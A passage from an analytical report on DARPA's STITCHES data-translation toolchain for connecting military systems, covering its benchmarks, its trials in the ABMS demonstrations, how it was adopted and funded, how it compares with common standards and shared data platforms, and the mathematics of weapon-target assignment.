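| Change the unit of time | 2,891 Mbit/s, 0.7 ms | 2,889 Mbit/s, 0.7 ms | 1,972 Mbit/s, 1.1 ms | 1,967 Mbit/s, 1.2 ms |
| Swap latitude and longitude | 1,035 Mbit/s, 1.1 ms | 1,042 Mbit/s, 1.2 ms | 1,100 Mbit/s, 1.5 ms | 1,058 Mbit/s, 1.6 ms |
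| Change all fields | 963 Mbit/s, 1.2 ms | 898 Mbit/s, 1.3 ms | 685 Mbit/s, 2.0 ms | 755 Mbit/s, 1.9 ms |

In C++, the chain performed about as well as the handwritten code. With no conversion, each moved about 2.9 gigabits a second with a delay of 0.7 milliseconds. With every field converted, the chain moved 0.96 gigabits a second with a delay of 1.2 milliseconds, and the handwritten code moved 0.90 gigabits a second with a delay of 1.3 milliseconds. In Java, the chain was about 9 per cent slower than the handwritten code in the hardest case.

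Most of the slowdown came from handling the detections. Changing the time made no measurable difference in C++, but swapping latitude and longitude, which takes hardly any arithmetic, cut the speed by almost two-thirds. A likely reason is that each message has one time but many detections, and the program has to go through all of them.

These are good results for the question the engineers asked, but the test conditions were favourable. According to Fortunato, all the programs ran on one ordinary four-core workstation, so no data crossed a network. The execution monitors and authentication codes were off, and the briefing gives no figures for the slowdown they cause. The chain also had only one link between different systems' formats. The test didn't cover a route through the formats of four or five companies, which would give the compiler more to clean up.

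Even so, conversion is unlikely to be the slow part of a kill chain. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second covers about 40 centimetres in 1.3 milliseconds. The five-minute delays in the White Sands rehearsal were more than 200,000 times as long. Tactical radios also carry far less than a gigabit a second, so the radio would usually limit the data rate before the generated code did.

Build time also has to stay manageable as a configuration grows. Fortunato tested this with a wide-view camera, a tracker, a display, a program that directs sensors, and a growing number of narrow-view cameras. With N narrow-view cameras there are N + 4 systems and 3N + 5 connections, so 20 cameras make 24 systems and 65 connections. The build times on the chart are in seconds and were again measured with the monitors off. The number of connections grows slowly because each added camera connects to the same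 three programs. If every system had to exchange data with every other, 24 systems would need 24 × 23 = 552 one-way connections.

### The work that people still do

Tim Grayson of DARPA told Breaking Defense that "the tool is auto-writing software instead of a human." In early trials, he said, military operators chose combinations of systems and had the software to join them in about 45 minutes. Jones similarly wrote that the work takes minutes to hours instead of months to years.

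Both figures leave out most of the human work, because timing starts when the systems are already in the graph. Fortunato estimated that adding a system takes days. An engineer models its messages, finishes the interface and agrees on conversion rules with at least one other team. Engineers must repeat this work for each new version of the system. Building a configuration then takes hours, as an engineer lists the connections, adds any missing rules and runs the toolchain. If a force updates each of its 60 systems once a year and each update takes three days, upkeep takes 180 working days, which is most of one engineer's year. That is little work by the standards of defence software, provided that the people who understand each system are available and willing to share what they know.

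In Fortunato's account, STITCHES is closer to a route planner joined to a compiler than to artificial intelligence that writes software, as Breaking Defense described it. People supply the meaning of every field and every conversion rule, and the software finds a route through the rules and turns it into efficient code. This makes errors easier to trace than in a system that learns conversions from examples, because a person wrote the rule used at each step.

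Garza and Quadri (2024), in *Bridging the Interoperability Gap Using Large Language Models and STITCHES*, report that the rule language is hard for programmers with no experience of functional programming, a style built around composing functions. Some engineers had come to believe STITCHES could quickly integrate anything, while others considered it too difficult to use.

Garza and Quadri tried to have a language model write the rules. They extracted 324 pieces of rule code from the toolchain's public release and wrote descriptions for 42 of them by hand. They expanded these into 1,680 training examples and used them to train Phi-3, a small model that can run on local hardware. The model handled simple requests and followed the language's structure. On harder requests, it called a function that doesn't exist and got the mathematics wrong. It wrote code with correct syntax to convert aircraft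 position broadcasts into the format of a military simulation standard, but Garza and Quadri had not checked the calculations.

Phi-3 was small even in 2024, so its mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do. Better models will still have the problem in the last example, though, because a compiler that rejects a nonexistent function will accept a well-formed rule that puts an aircraft in the wrong place. Somebody who understands both formats has to check the rule, and such people were already scarce.

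Companies have been automating this step in other ways. Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating CJADC2 “Interoperability” Factory* (2025) says that the company generates STITCHES rules from engineering models of the systems and that this significantly reduces time and labour, but it gives no figures. People there still make the final decisions when refining and validating the result. According to the Mitchell Institute, units in the field would also need skilled staff to configure the software and install the code.

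### Who decides what to connect

According to Deloitte, Jones described the aim as letting users answer the question "What do you want to create?" without working out how to code it. The 2016 toolchain required a very exact answer, such as an engineer's request to send a given radar's dwell messages to a given tracker. A commander could not ask it for the best way to find and hit a mobile launcher. STITCHES performs only the first of the five functions, connecting, and relies on someone else to pair, plan and choose.

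The same division applies when a configuration has to change during a mission. Suppose one radar feeds a tracker and another stands by as a backup. The toolchain can build both connections in advance, with a switch that passes only the active radar's messages. But Fortunato described deciding when to switch as a hard problem outside the project's scope. A person or a separate mission-management program has to decide and send a message that changes the mode.

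The number of alternatives to prepare in this way grows quickly. Two radars and two trackers give 2 × 2 = 4 modes, and ten stages with two options each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Engineers can define each stage separately instead of writing out every mode, but they still have to foresee every option. If the enemy destroys both radars and the only one left is of a type that nobody included, someone has to define a new configuration and run the toolchain again. That takes 45 minutes or more, which is fast enough for planning the next mission but too slow to respond to a cruise missile already in flight.

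Fortunato acknowledged that the 2016 version did not robustly handle transients, the moments when the system is changing from one mode to another. For instance, a message from the old radar may still be on its way when the new one takes over, so the tracker could count one aircraft twice or lose it briefly. Even a brief loss can send the kill chain back to the fix step.

Another restriction, which matters more for a web than for a chain, was that each system could belong directly to only one configuration at a time. The 2016 version could get round this by treating a finished combination as a single system and connecting it to others, so that a display already joined to one radar could also receive tracks from another sensor. Fortunato called this an early prototype of what real operations would need, where one radar may have to serve several kill chains at once.

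## Common standards or automatic translation

Militaries have usually made their systems compatible by agreeing on a common standard. With STITCHES, each team keeps its own format and software converts between the formats. Either approach takes far less work than joining systems one pair at a time, because N systems have N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, or 4,950 for 100 systems. Breaking Defense used this arithmetic to explain why DARPA wanted an alternative to coding by hand, but misprinted the figure as 4,590.

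| Systems | Pairwise connections | Adapters to one standard | Fewest agreements that connect a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 19 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 | 99 |

The pairwise figures count a connection between every two systems because a kill web is meant to allow combinations that nobody planned. If each of 100 systems exchanged data with only 4 known partners, 100 × 4 / 2 = 200 connections would be enough instead of 4,950, and engineers could build them by hand.

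The table shows almost no difference between a standard and a graph, but a graph doesn't need everyone's agreement. If 99 teams each write rules for converting between their own format and one popular format, that format becomes a common standard without a vote. Every conversion then takes at most two steps, but it can carry only the data that the popular format has fields for.

### What standards do well

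Link 16 standardizes the radio and the time slots as well as the messages, while STITCHES deals only with the messages. Two aircraft with the right Link 16 equipment and a place in the network plan can exchange tracks without anyone writing code for that pair.

The Air Force has newer standards for other connections. Open Mission Systems (OMS) applies inside an aircraft. Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*, an Air Force page for developers, describes OMS as a standard layer between replaceable hardware or software components. The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) covers the messages that systems exchange to direct a mission. In July 2026 the Air Force published a broader architecture that absorbs OMS, and a companion for the software that flies drones.

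Both new architectures separate mission software from the systems that keep an aircraft flying safely. According to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*, this lets engineers update the mission software without affecting airworthiness and lets the Air Force replace one company's product with another's. A translator can't do this, because it connects finished systems without changing how they are built.

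Some evidence suggests that the autonomy standard works on new aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture* reported in February 2026 that two software companies, RTX Collins and Shield AI, were using it on drones from two manufacturers. Conditions were favourable because the Air Force was buying the drones and could make the standard a condition of purchase.

### Thirty years of asking for open systems

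*Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires major weapon programmes that entered development after 1 January 2019 to use a modular open system approach "to the maximum extent practicable". Programmes using this approach build weapons from parts that engineers can replace separately and that connect at well-defined interfaces. Congress extended the requirement to other acquisition programmes in 2021.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) examined 20 programmes and found that 14 reported using the approach, including all six of the Army's. None of the 20 had formally analysed its costs and benefits, so officials worried about the cost of early design work had no estimate of later savings to compare it with. The B-52's radar upgrade kept most of its proprietary design because opening it would have cost too much, though it got displays with open interfaces. GAO concluded that adoption was still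 inconsistent 30 years after the Pentagon began encouraging open specifications for weapon electronics. The Pentagon agreed with all 14 of GAO's recommendations. In its annual assessment in June 2025, GAO found that most programmes reported using the approach.

These counts are weak evidence of readiness for a kill web, because the programmes reported their own status and had different aims. A weapon can be modular inside and still be unable to exchange data with anything else. The Army's new helicopter engine, for example, is on the list because it has open interfaces with the aircraft around it. Those interfaces make the engine easier to install, but they don't help a helicopter pass target data to a howitzer.

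In December 2025 Congress replaced the requirement that the military services ensure major interfaces use widely supported standards wherever practicable. The services must now ensure that programmes define these interfaces and supply the documents another company needs to connect to them, according to *FY 2026 NDAA*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. US law has therefore moved away from common standards and towards the information that translation software needs.

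An Army directive that took effect on 24 August 2026 takes the same approach. Edwards (2026) reports in *Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces* that the directive covers old and new systems, whatever they cost. Contractors must provide documented two-way interfaces and may not use proprietary formats that restrict integration. But the directive lists five acceptable protocols and allows similar ones, so a radar and a launcher could both comply and still need a translator.

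### The case for translation

Standards take a long time to agree on and then keep changing. An Air Force Life Cycle Management Center briefing lists separate standards for mission systems, command messages, sensors and weapons, as well as the new architectures meant to bring order to them. UCI has reached version 3.0. If a new version changes a message, two aircraft using different versions can misread each other, even though both comply with the standard, until someone updates one or writes a converter.

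*Achieving Warfighting Lethality via System and Semantic System-of-Systems Model-Based Engineering* (Hunt, Allport and colleagues, 2021) describes how an aging system tends to accumulate standards. For example, five applications use one standard, eight use another and three use a third, and engineers build gateways between the groups. Three standards need only 3 gateways, but ten would need 45, so the pairwise problem returns, now between standards instead of applications. Standards also lag behind technology, because a committee can't define a field for a measurement that no sensor yet makes. In a translation graph, two teams can add the field as soon as they both need it.

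In May 2026, the Army tried a faster way of connecting old equipment. DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026) describes a month-long event at Fort Carson that drew hundreds of engineers from more than 50 companies. To take part, a company had to reveal its interfaces to the Army and its competitors. The engineers began with air defence and anti-drone systems, and by the end of the month some of the newly connected equipment was in the Middle East. MeriTalk's *Army Pushes First Jailbroken Defense Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the aim was to replace proprietary interfaces, some decades old, with documented ones.

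This supports part of the case for translation, since engineers connected old systems in weeks without waiting for a redesign. But a manager at Anduril, one of the companies, described the goal as a "common interface layer", which is closer to a standard. DefenseScoop gives no figures for how well the connections worked. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll thought each company had been waiting for the others to move first. If so, much of the obstacle was commercial, and better translation software would not have removed that part, because engineers can't write conversion rules for an interface whose owner keeps it secret.

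### Where translation should fail

A translator can sometimes estimate information that the source never sent, but the estimate may be poor. Suppose a weapon needs a target's speed, but the sensor reports only the target's position, once a second and accurate to within 50 metres. A translator that stores the previous position can calculate a speed, but if the two position errors are in opposite directions, that speed could be wrong by as much as 100 metres a second. A standard doesn't measure speed either, but a buyer who makes speed a required field can reject the next sensor that doesn't provide it.

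A chain of conversions can lose precision. Suppose a radar locates a target to within 10 metres, but its data can only reach the weapon's format through an intermediate format that rounds latitude to the nearest hundredth of a degree, or about 1.1 kilometres. The rounding can add up to about 550 metres of error, even if the weapon's format shows six decimal places.

Losing the radar's margin of error can do more damage than rounding. If the middle format has no field for it and the weapon's format requires one, the rule's author has to fill in a default, which the weapon will process as if it were measured. Engineers can fix both problems by writing a direct rule from radar to weapon, but they have to notice them first. Comparing translation routes can reveal the rounding only if there is a second route. Common standards also round numbers, but their users can look up by how much.

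Fields may have the same format but different meanings. Hunt and colleagues give the example of a message that contains an identifier, a time and a position. The position could be where an aircraft is now, the next point on its route, where someone has ordered it to go, or where its sensor has detected a target. The data types are the same in every case, so a compiler would accept a rule that turned a friendly aircraft's own position into a target.

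Agreement between two teams on a STITCHES rule is a good safeguard for a single link, but a chain of links also connects teams that have never spoken to each other. One pair of teams may decide that "possible contact" is close enough to "contact", and another pair that "contact" is close enough to "confirmed target". Each decision looks reasonable, but a report that passes through both links changes from "possible contact" to "confirmed target".

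The timing of messages can also carry meaning. Hunt and colleagues point out that some systems treat a regular status message as a sign that the sender is working. If a gateway saved bandwidth by forwarding only messages whose content had changed, a working radar would appear to have failed.

Hunt and Allport founded Skayl, a company that specialises in the detailed data modelling their paper recommends, and one of their co-authors is active in the consortium behind a competing avionics standard. They describe STITCHES as one of several promising efforts that still need to improve, but they report no trial comparing their own method with it. Their examples are convincing without such a trial, but their view that detailed models are the answer needs better evidence.

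Even when software converts every message correctly, one aircraft can look like two. If two radars track it under different numbers, a commander may fire two missiles at it unless the receiving software recognises that both reports describe the same object.

It is harder to notice when software counts one observation as two. Suppose two radars independently locate a target, each with a typical error of 100 metres. Averaging their reports reduces the typical error to 100/√2, or about 71 metres. If both reports are copies of one radar's observation that arrived by different routes, the error is still 100 metres, but the software will show 71. Engineers can prevent this by labelling each observation with its origin and keeping the label through every conversion, so that the receiver can discard copies. A standard can go further and make one unit responsible for reporting each target, but that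 requires agreement about how units behave, which a conversion rule can't create.

A message translator cannot overcome incompatible radios or encryption, because it can start only after a radio has received the signal and another device has decrypted it. Tim Grayson of DARPA told Breaking Defense that the network underneath was "a bunch of clunky old tactical radios". To connect two aircraft with different radios, a force needs a gateway that carries both types and both sets of encryption keys, which makes the gateway an attractive target. A common radio standard avoids the need for a gateway, but only for aircraft that have the equipment.

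### One shared model on one platform

Another approach is to bring everyone's data into one platform and describe it with a single model, often called an ontology. The model defines types of objects, such as units, sensors, tracks and weapons, and their properties and relationships. For example, a message giving the volume of a fuel tank is of little use unless the model links the tank to a particular aircraft.

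Engineers map each system to the platform's data model once, so 100 systems need 100 mappings, the same as with a standard. Unlike a standard, which only governs messages in transit, the platform keeps a lasting record of each object. Reports from two radars can update the same track, which every application then displays. Someone still has to write the rule for deciding when two reports describe the same object, but only once for all the applications. Palantir's Maven Smart System works this way.

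The Army is building a shared data layer into its Next Generation Command and Control programme, which also has layers for applications, computing infrastructure and communications. *GAO Offers Recommendations for Army Network Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that two infantry divisions have prototypes, under agreements with Anduril and Lockheed Martin. The Army requested about $3.3 billion for the programme in fiscal 2026. The largest shares would go to communications and infrastructure, which units need to reach the shared data. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO found no lifetime cost estimate for the whole effort.

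The main commercial risk is dependence on the supplier. GAO had already criticised the Pentagon for often developing weapons that only one contractor can update or maintain. A shared platform could create the same problem across a whole army, because one company may control both the data and the definitions needed to interpret it. If 50 systems feed a platform and 30 applications use its data model, changing supplier could require 50 new mappings and 30 rewritten applications, even if the Army could export every record.

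Hiring two suppliers gives the Army an alternative, but if their models differ, the Army will need a translator between its own divisions. The August 2026 directive offers some protection by requiring contractors to give the Army access to a system's data and functions, and by barring them from withdrawing an interface unless they provide an equal or better one at no extra cost. The Army would be in a stronger position if it also owned the model.

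### Which conditions favour which approach

Common standards are the best choice for new equipment when one buyer can refuse anything that doesn't comply and the same kinds of data will be in use for decades. They are also best where many users share a scarce radio channel, because automatic translation can't assign them time slots.

Translation suits old systems that nobody will redesign, allies whom the Pentagon can't order to adopt its formats, and combinations that nobody foresaw. It works best when the chain of translations is short and someone understands the systems at both ends. A long chain may be good enough to put a symbol on a map, but data that guides a weapon should be translated by a direct rule that engineers have tested for that purpose.

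A shared platform is most useful in a headquarters with reliable links and many programs that use the same data. It is least suited to aircraft that have to keep working when jamming cuts them off, because each would need its own copy of the data and the copies would soon differ.

A force can combine these approaches, and Congress allowed for this in 2021. The U.S. Code directs the Pentagon to require contractors to deliver machine-readable interfaces, with documents explaining what the fields mean and a definition of how each interface relates to existing standards. That definition is much like a link in the STITCHES graph, and the law lets the Pentagon use STITCHES or an equivalent to supply it.

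Congress also ordered at least three demonstrations of such software connecting previously incompatible systems from several services, and an evaluation of whether it removed the need for strict common standards. The software could remove much of that need for message formats, but forces would still have to agree on radios, encryption keys and who reports which target.

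## STITCHES in exercises and in service

The best-documented military trial of STITCHES is the Air Force's second ABMS demonstration, held from 31 August to 4 September 2020. The demonstration, which included the howitzer shot at White Sands, also used ACK, DARPA's decision aid. DARPA said both tools had played "a critical role".

### A crisis in one morning

The scenario compressed a growing confrontation with Russia into the morning of 3 September. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moving from Situational Awareness to C2* (2020), Russian moves abroad led the United States to raise its alert levels and prepare deployments. Russia answered with a cyber attack, then jammed American satellites and dazzled them with lasers. Ships playing the enemy harassed Navy and Coast Guard vessels, and small drones attacked a convoy at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Finally, six mock cruise missiles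 attacked.

Many of the forces were real, including a destroyer in the Gulf of Mexico, fighters that scrambled with support from tankers and radar aircraft, and two transport planes that delivered a Marine Corps rocket launcher and a team to defend an airfield. Pope's *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together* lists 35 military platforms or platform types, 30 locations, 70 industry teams and 65 government teams.

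At Joint Base Andrews, software merged about 60 data feeds into one map. An officer who clicked on a base in Alaska could see how many F-22s were on alert and what fuel and weapons they had, then order them into the air from a menu. To take part, companies had to write their software for a common architecture. The demonstration therefore relied on both a shared standard and translation, so it is hard to tell how much STITCHES contributed to the result.

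### What "machine to machine" meant

Preston Dunlap, who managed ABMS as the Air Force's chief architect, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "in about half the cases" the decision to strike with a particular weapon went from machine to machine. Dunlap meant that the weapon's operator used the same software environment as the command post. The operator accepted the task on a screen and received the target's track automatically. A person was still at each end, and the software replaced the phone call or chat message between them.

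Dunlap said this left no room for mistakes or human error. It does prevent people from mishearing or mistyping a position, but if the track is wrong, the weapon's operator immediately receives the wrong position. Dunlap did not say how many cases there were, so it is unclear how many strikes "half" represents.

Commanders could use the menu to accept a suggested course of action, pick their own response, or leave the target alone. Officers trained to coordinate forces across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace then gave the weapons' crews the go-ahead.

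The two senior officials present disagreed about the suggestions. General Glen VanHerck, head of Northern Command, said that watching the software had removed any scepticism about it. According to Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020), Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said of the tools that generated courses of action, "I would not give it the check box." Roper's judgement deserves more weight because he was promoting ABMS and had reason to declare success. In Defense News' *Behind the scenes of the US Air Force’s second test* (2020), Chris Brose of Anduril, one of the companies involved, said it was still building the function that recommends which weapon to use against a target.

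Roper said the kill chain took seconds instead of minutes. Officials compared this with 12 minutes, their figure for normal practice, but the published accounts describe no second run in which staff handled the same attack by telephone. The teams had also rehearsed, and their programmers could repair faulty code in about a minute, both of which favoured speed. Even so, connections between the four test ranges kept dropping out, partly because of the weather, which Roper told Breaking Defense was "something we fought with all day."

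### What ACK and STITCHES contributed

DARPA describes one air-defence episode in which a commander had to respond quickly to incoming threats:

1. ACK analysed thousands of options and recommended which assets to use and a "play" for directing them.
2. The commander selected the play.
3. ACK sent it to two other programs, an application for managing incidents and a ground-based fire-control system.
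4. Automated messages over Link 16 scrambled fighters and directed the interception of the cruise missiles.

STITCHES handled the communication between the machines. In this episode, software did the connecting, pairing and planning, and the commander chose.

DARPA published no measurements with this account. It did not report how many systems STITCHES joined, how long engineers needed to join them, the delay or error rate of the messages, or what the commander's staff would have chosen without ACK. The phrase "thousands of options" describes only the size of the search, not the quality of the recommendation, and an ordinary laptop can list several thousand chains in an instant.

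The two tools' role in the demonstration's most famous shot is also doubtful. Deptula and Penney, in *Accelerating the Air Force's Ability to Adapt and Win*, call ACK and STITCHES "key" to shooting down a target with the howitzer. But the gun "was operated independently of all other ABMS sensors", according to Hamish Malin, a chief engineer quoted in Naval Surface Warfare Center Dahlgren Division's *Showing the Skills* (2021). That Navy laboratory led the gun system's development. The system had its own radar and fire control. It shared its tracks with the wider network, and a commander used them to direct it to engage.

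The shot is therefore good evidence that one service's command post could send an order to another service's gun, but poor evidence that one unit's sensor could guide another unit's weapon, which is the harder task in a kill web. The F-16's success that week matches DARPA's account better, because that account mentions fighters and not the howitzer, but the published accounts do not link the F-16's shot to a recommendation from ACK. Roper declined to tell Defense News whether the defenders had stopped all six missiles.

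### Official verdicts on the demonstrations

The Air Force asked for $302 million for ABMS in fiscal 2021, and Congress provided $158.5 million. Lawmakers cited "unjustified growth and forward financing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, and the Air Force cancelled a demonstration planned for the Pacific in spring 2021.

An expert committee reported in the National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022) that evidence of the programme's performance was limited in scale and scope. Most of it came from demonstrations rather than operations, where physical constraints might reduce performance. The committee supported the new Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, in wanting to measure whether ABMS improved on existing command and control. Its findings concern ABMS as a whole, so they neither confirm nor refute DARPA's claims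 about STITCHES.

The Air Force moved its money from demonstrations to equipment. Its first planned purchase was a set of pods for KC-46 tankers, costing $170 million that year, to relay data between F-22s and F-35s. Message translation alone could not have relayed that data. *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, by the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that by fiscal 2024 only one part of ABMS, a cloud-based command system, had an operational test scheduled. The Air Force's testers postponed an assessment of it that year because the software was immature.

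### A tool between programme offices

Nobody was set up to pay for STITCHES. The Pentagon buys most equipment through programme offices, each responsible for a particular system. Tim Grayson of DARPA told FedScoop that STITCHES "falls in the seams" between these offices (*DARPA program that could enable JADC2 at risk of slipping*).

Suppose connecting a radar to a launcher costs $1 million and is worth $800,000 to each system's users. The connection is worth $1.6 million in total, but neither system's office would gain enough to pay for it alone. Even within one programme, connections compete with weapons for money. Deptula and Penney write that the Air Force considered giving the F-22 the F-35's data link, then dropped the idea because of cost and changing requirements. The upgrades that went ahead focused on missiles and ground attack.

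The budget rules added a second difficulty. Congress funds research separately from sustainment, the upkeep of equipment already in service. Officials could not agree on which budget should pay for STITCHES, because it produces new software, but often for old systems. DARPA's own funding was due to run out in spring 2021. The code would remain available to authorised users, but Grayson warned that the team that had built the existing graph would disband.

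Grayson thought the services mainly needed staff who would use the tools to plan missions. In July 2021 Grayson told a Mitchell Institute event that the task was "not buying technology, but buying bodies", Army Times reported. DARPA had about 20 such programmes, and Grayson said many of them needed no further development. But the Pentagon usually treated anything from DARPA as unfinished research and looked for a conventional acquisition programme to complete it.

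The Mitchell Institute agreed that there was a shortage of people and proposed training integration officers for individual units. Unlike Grayson, it also wanted a dedicated programme office and a separate acquisition programme for each tool. That would provide a budget and someone to defend it, but it would also return the software to the slow process that the institute blamed for the delay. Keeping a toolchain up to date takes money as well as trained officers, and a funded office achieves little if no unit knows how to use the tools.

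Grayson's claim that the technology was ready is less convincing for STITCHES because its rule language is difficult. Better software could also ease the staff shortage. If ordinary engineers could learn the language in a week, fewer specialists would be needed.

### The move to an electronic warfare wing

In July 2021, STITCHES officially became an Air Force programme and a fielded system. Defense Daily reports that a large exercise marked the transition. It involved F-22s, F-16s, A-10 attack aircraft and MQ-9s, while T-38 training jets imitated low-flying cruise missiles. STITCHES helped feed the shared picture of the battlefield, drawing on satellite imagery and Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to analyse imagery with AI. Here it was used to inform people, which is less demanding than guiding a weapon. Dunlap compared the tool to Google Translate, except that it has to work out each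 translation only once.

The new owner was the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, an electronic warfare unit that the Air Force had activated a month earlier. The wing set up the STITCHES Warfighter Application Team to teach other units and act as a help desk. Grayson told Army Times that anyone in the Air Force with an integration problem would be able to call the team, whether to add a box to an aircraft or to prepare a large exercise. The team resembled the "geek squads" that Grayson had told FedScoop the tool needed.

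Although the tool was officially "fielded", in November 2021 the wing was still aiming to reach initial operational capability, the point at which a unit can first use a system for its mission, by the following summer. Colonel William Young, the wing's commander, said that the direct handover might be a way to "cheat the valley of death", the gap in which research projects fail for lack of a military buyer. According to Reilly (2021), in *STITCHES transition to 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing*, Young wanted skilled people to start using imperfect software at once, so that the Air Force would learn from experience what to ask for.

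The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing began Project 212 in autumn 2021 with other defence organisations and industry. On 28 June 2022 the project team carried out an in-flight demonstration at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. A photograph published by the wing shows the team afterwards beside an EC-130H Compass Call, a jamming aircraft (350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, 2022). Carkhuff reports in *350th Spectrum Warfare Wing and Partners Demonstrate New EMS Capabilities* that STITCHES gave users access to applications, while a cloud-based program distributed files for a companion product called Missionware. Jimmy Jones, who had managed SoSITE at DARPA and now led the wing's STITCHES team, said they had created a new electronic warfare capability from existing systems without changing those systems' standards.

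Project 212 is better evidence of adoption than the 2020 demonstration, because an Air Force unit was using the tool for the kind of work it normally does. Jones's move also shows that some of DARPA's expertise was kept after the handover. The test is weak evidence of performance, because Carkhuff does not identify the new capability or say how long it took to create, how well it worked, or whether the wing had met its summer deadline.

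### Since 2022

There is little public information about STITCHES after Project 212. Garza and Quadri wrote in 2024 that engineers had integrated "many systems" at government-sponsored events, but they did not name the systems or say how many there were. Their training data came from a public release, which shows that the toolchain was available outside the wing. Lockheed Martin's work on automating the rules suggests that at least one large contractor still thought the format was worth supporting in 2025.

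The 350th Wing was also still active in September 2025, when its commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, told Breaking Defense that it had contributed to operations in the Middle East, the Indo-Pacific and Europe. He was describing the wing's electronic warfare work in general, so his statement does not establish that STITCHES was used in those operations.

Little is publicly known about how much the Air Force spends on STITCHES each year, how many systems it connects, or which combat units rely on it. Secrecy could explain some of this, since an electronic warfare wing has good reason not to disclose which systems it has connected. But public evidence would be about as scarce if STITCHES had remained a tool that a small team of specialists used on request.

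## Assigning weapons and sensors to targets as an optimisation problem

Once systems can exchange data, someone has to decide which weapon to use against which target. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, have studied this as the weapon-target assignment (WTA) problem since the 1950s. The aim is to minimise the expected total value of the targets that survive. WTA is the mathematical core of pairing, the second of the five functions that software might take over.

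### The static problem

In the static version, planners know all the targets and weapons, and all the weapons fire at once. The problem is to minimise

Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every weapon i, where each xᵢⱼ is 0 or 1.

- i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets.
- Vⱼ is the value of target j, a number that someone has chosen to express how much its destruction matters.
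- pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j, so 1 − pᵢⱼ is the probability that the target survives that weapon.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 if it doesn't. Any number to the power 0 is 1, so weapons that don't fire at a target have no effect on its product.
- Σⱼ means adding over all targets, and Πᵢ means multiplying over all weapons. The condition lets each weapon fire at most once.

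Multiplying together each shot's chance of failing gives the target's chance of surviving everything fired at it. This is correct only if the shots fail independently, the same assumption that weakened Lockheed Martin's filter for SoSITE.

Suppose target 1 is worth 10 and target 2 is worth 8. Weapon A destroys them with probability 0.9 and 0.8, and weapon B with probability 0.8 and 0.2. If both weapons fire, there are four possible assignments:

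| Weapon A | Weapon B | Left of target 1 | Left of target 2 | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Target 2 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Target 2 | Target 1 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Target 1 | Target 1 | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 8 | 8.2 |
| Target 2 | Target 2 | 10 | 8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.28 | 11.28 |

The best single shot is A at target 1, which removes 9 points on average. A commander who takes it first has only B left for target 2, and B is nearly useless there. The best plan uses A on target 2, even though it is less valuable, because only A is effective against it. This leaves 3.6 points instead of 7.4.

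### What the hardness proof implies

The product makes the problem nonlinear, because the value of a second shot depends on the first. Manne (1958) showed in *A Target-Assignment Problem* that a linear programme, which contains only sums and fixed multiples, usually comes close to the right answer. The method, which Manne credited to George Dantzig, uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum. A and B together leave target 1 a survival chance of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. In base-2 logarithms, the two weapons contribute 3.32 and 2.32, which sum to 5.64, and 2^−5.64 is 0.02. The curve that converts the sum back into a survival chance is smooth, so a few straight segments can approximate it.

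In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that WTA is NP-complete. Strictly, the result applies to the yes-or-no question of whether some assignment leaves no more than a given value k, as stated in *Weapon-target assignment problem* (2013). Checking a proposed assignment is easy, but no known method is guaranteed to find a qualifying one quickly in every large case. Such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) describes the 1986 result as proving WTA "at least weakly" NP-complete, which leaves open the possibility that the difficulty comes from numbers with very many digits. The 2014 paper also gives an efficient way to get as close to the optimum as the user likes when the number of targets is fixed.

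The proof concerns how the worst case grows as problems get larger without limit, so it doesn't predict how long a particular problem with 30 launchers will take. Trying every plan is impractical, since ten weapons that can each fire at one of ten targets or stay unused already give 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, plans. But a good method can rule out most of them without checking each one.

Some versions of the problem are easy to solve at any realistic size. If each target can receive at most one weapon, it becomes a standard assignment problem. *Feasibility Ceilings Before Learning* (2026), which studies drones that position themselves to intercept other drones, notes that the Hungarian method solves such problems exactly, in computing time that grows as the cube of the number of drones. If all the weapons are identical, choosing the best remaining shot each time is optimal.

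Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that if the targets are identical too, the best single salvo spreads the interceptors as evenly as possible. For example, suppose four interceptors, each with a 50% chance of hitting, are fired at two incoming missiles. If two interceptors go to each missile, an average of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 missiles survive. If each interceptor picks a missile at random, as might happen when launchers can't communicate, the average is 2 × 0.75⁴, or about 0.63.

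### Solving it exactly

*Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2003), a working paper that a journal published in 2007, reported that no existing exact method could handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. The paper used branch and bound, which divides the plans into groups and calculates the best result any plan in a group could achieve. If that result is no better than that of a plan already found, the software discards the whole group. In the example, once the software has found the plan that leaves 3.6, it can discard every plan that sends A to target 1, because even B's best remaining shot would leave 7.4.

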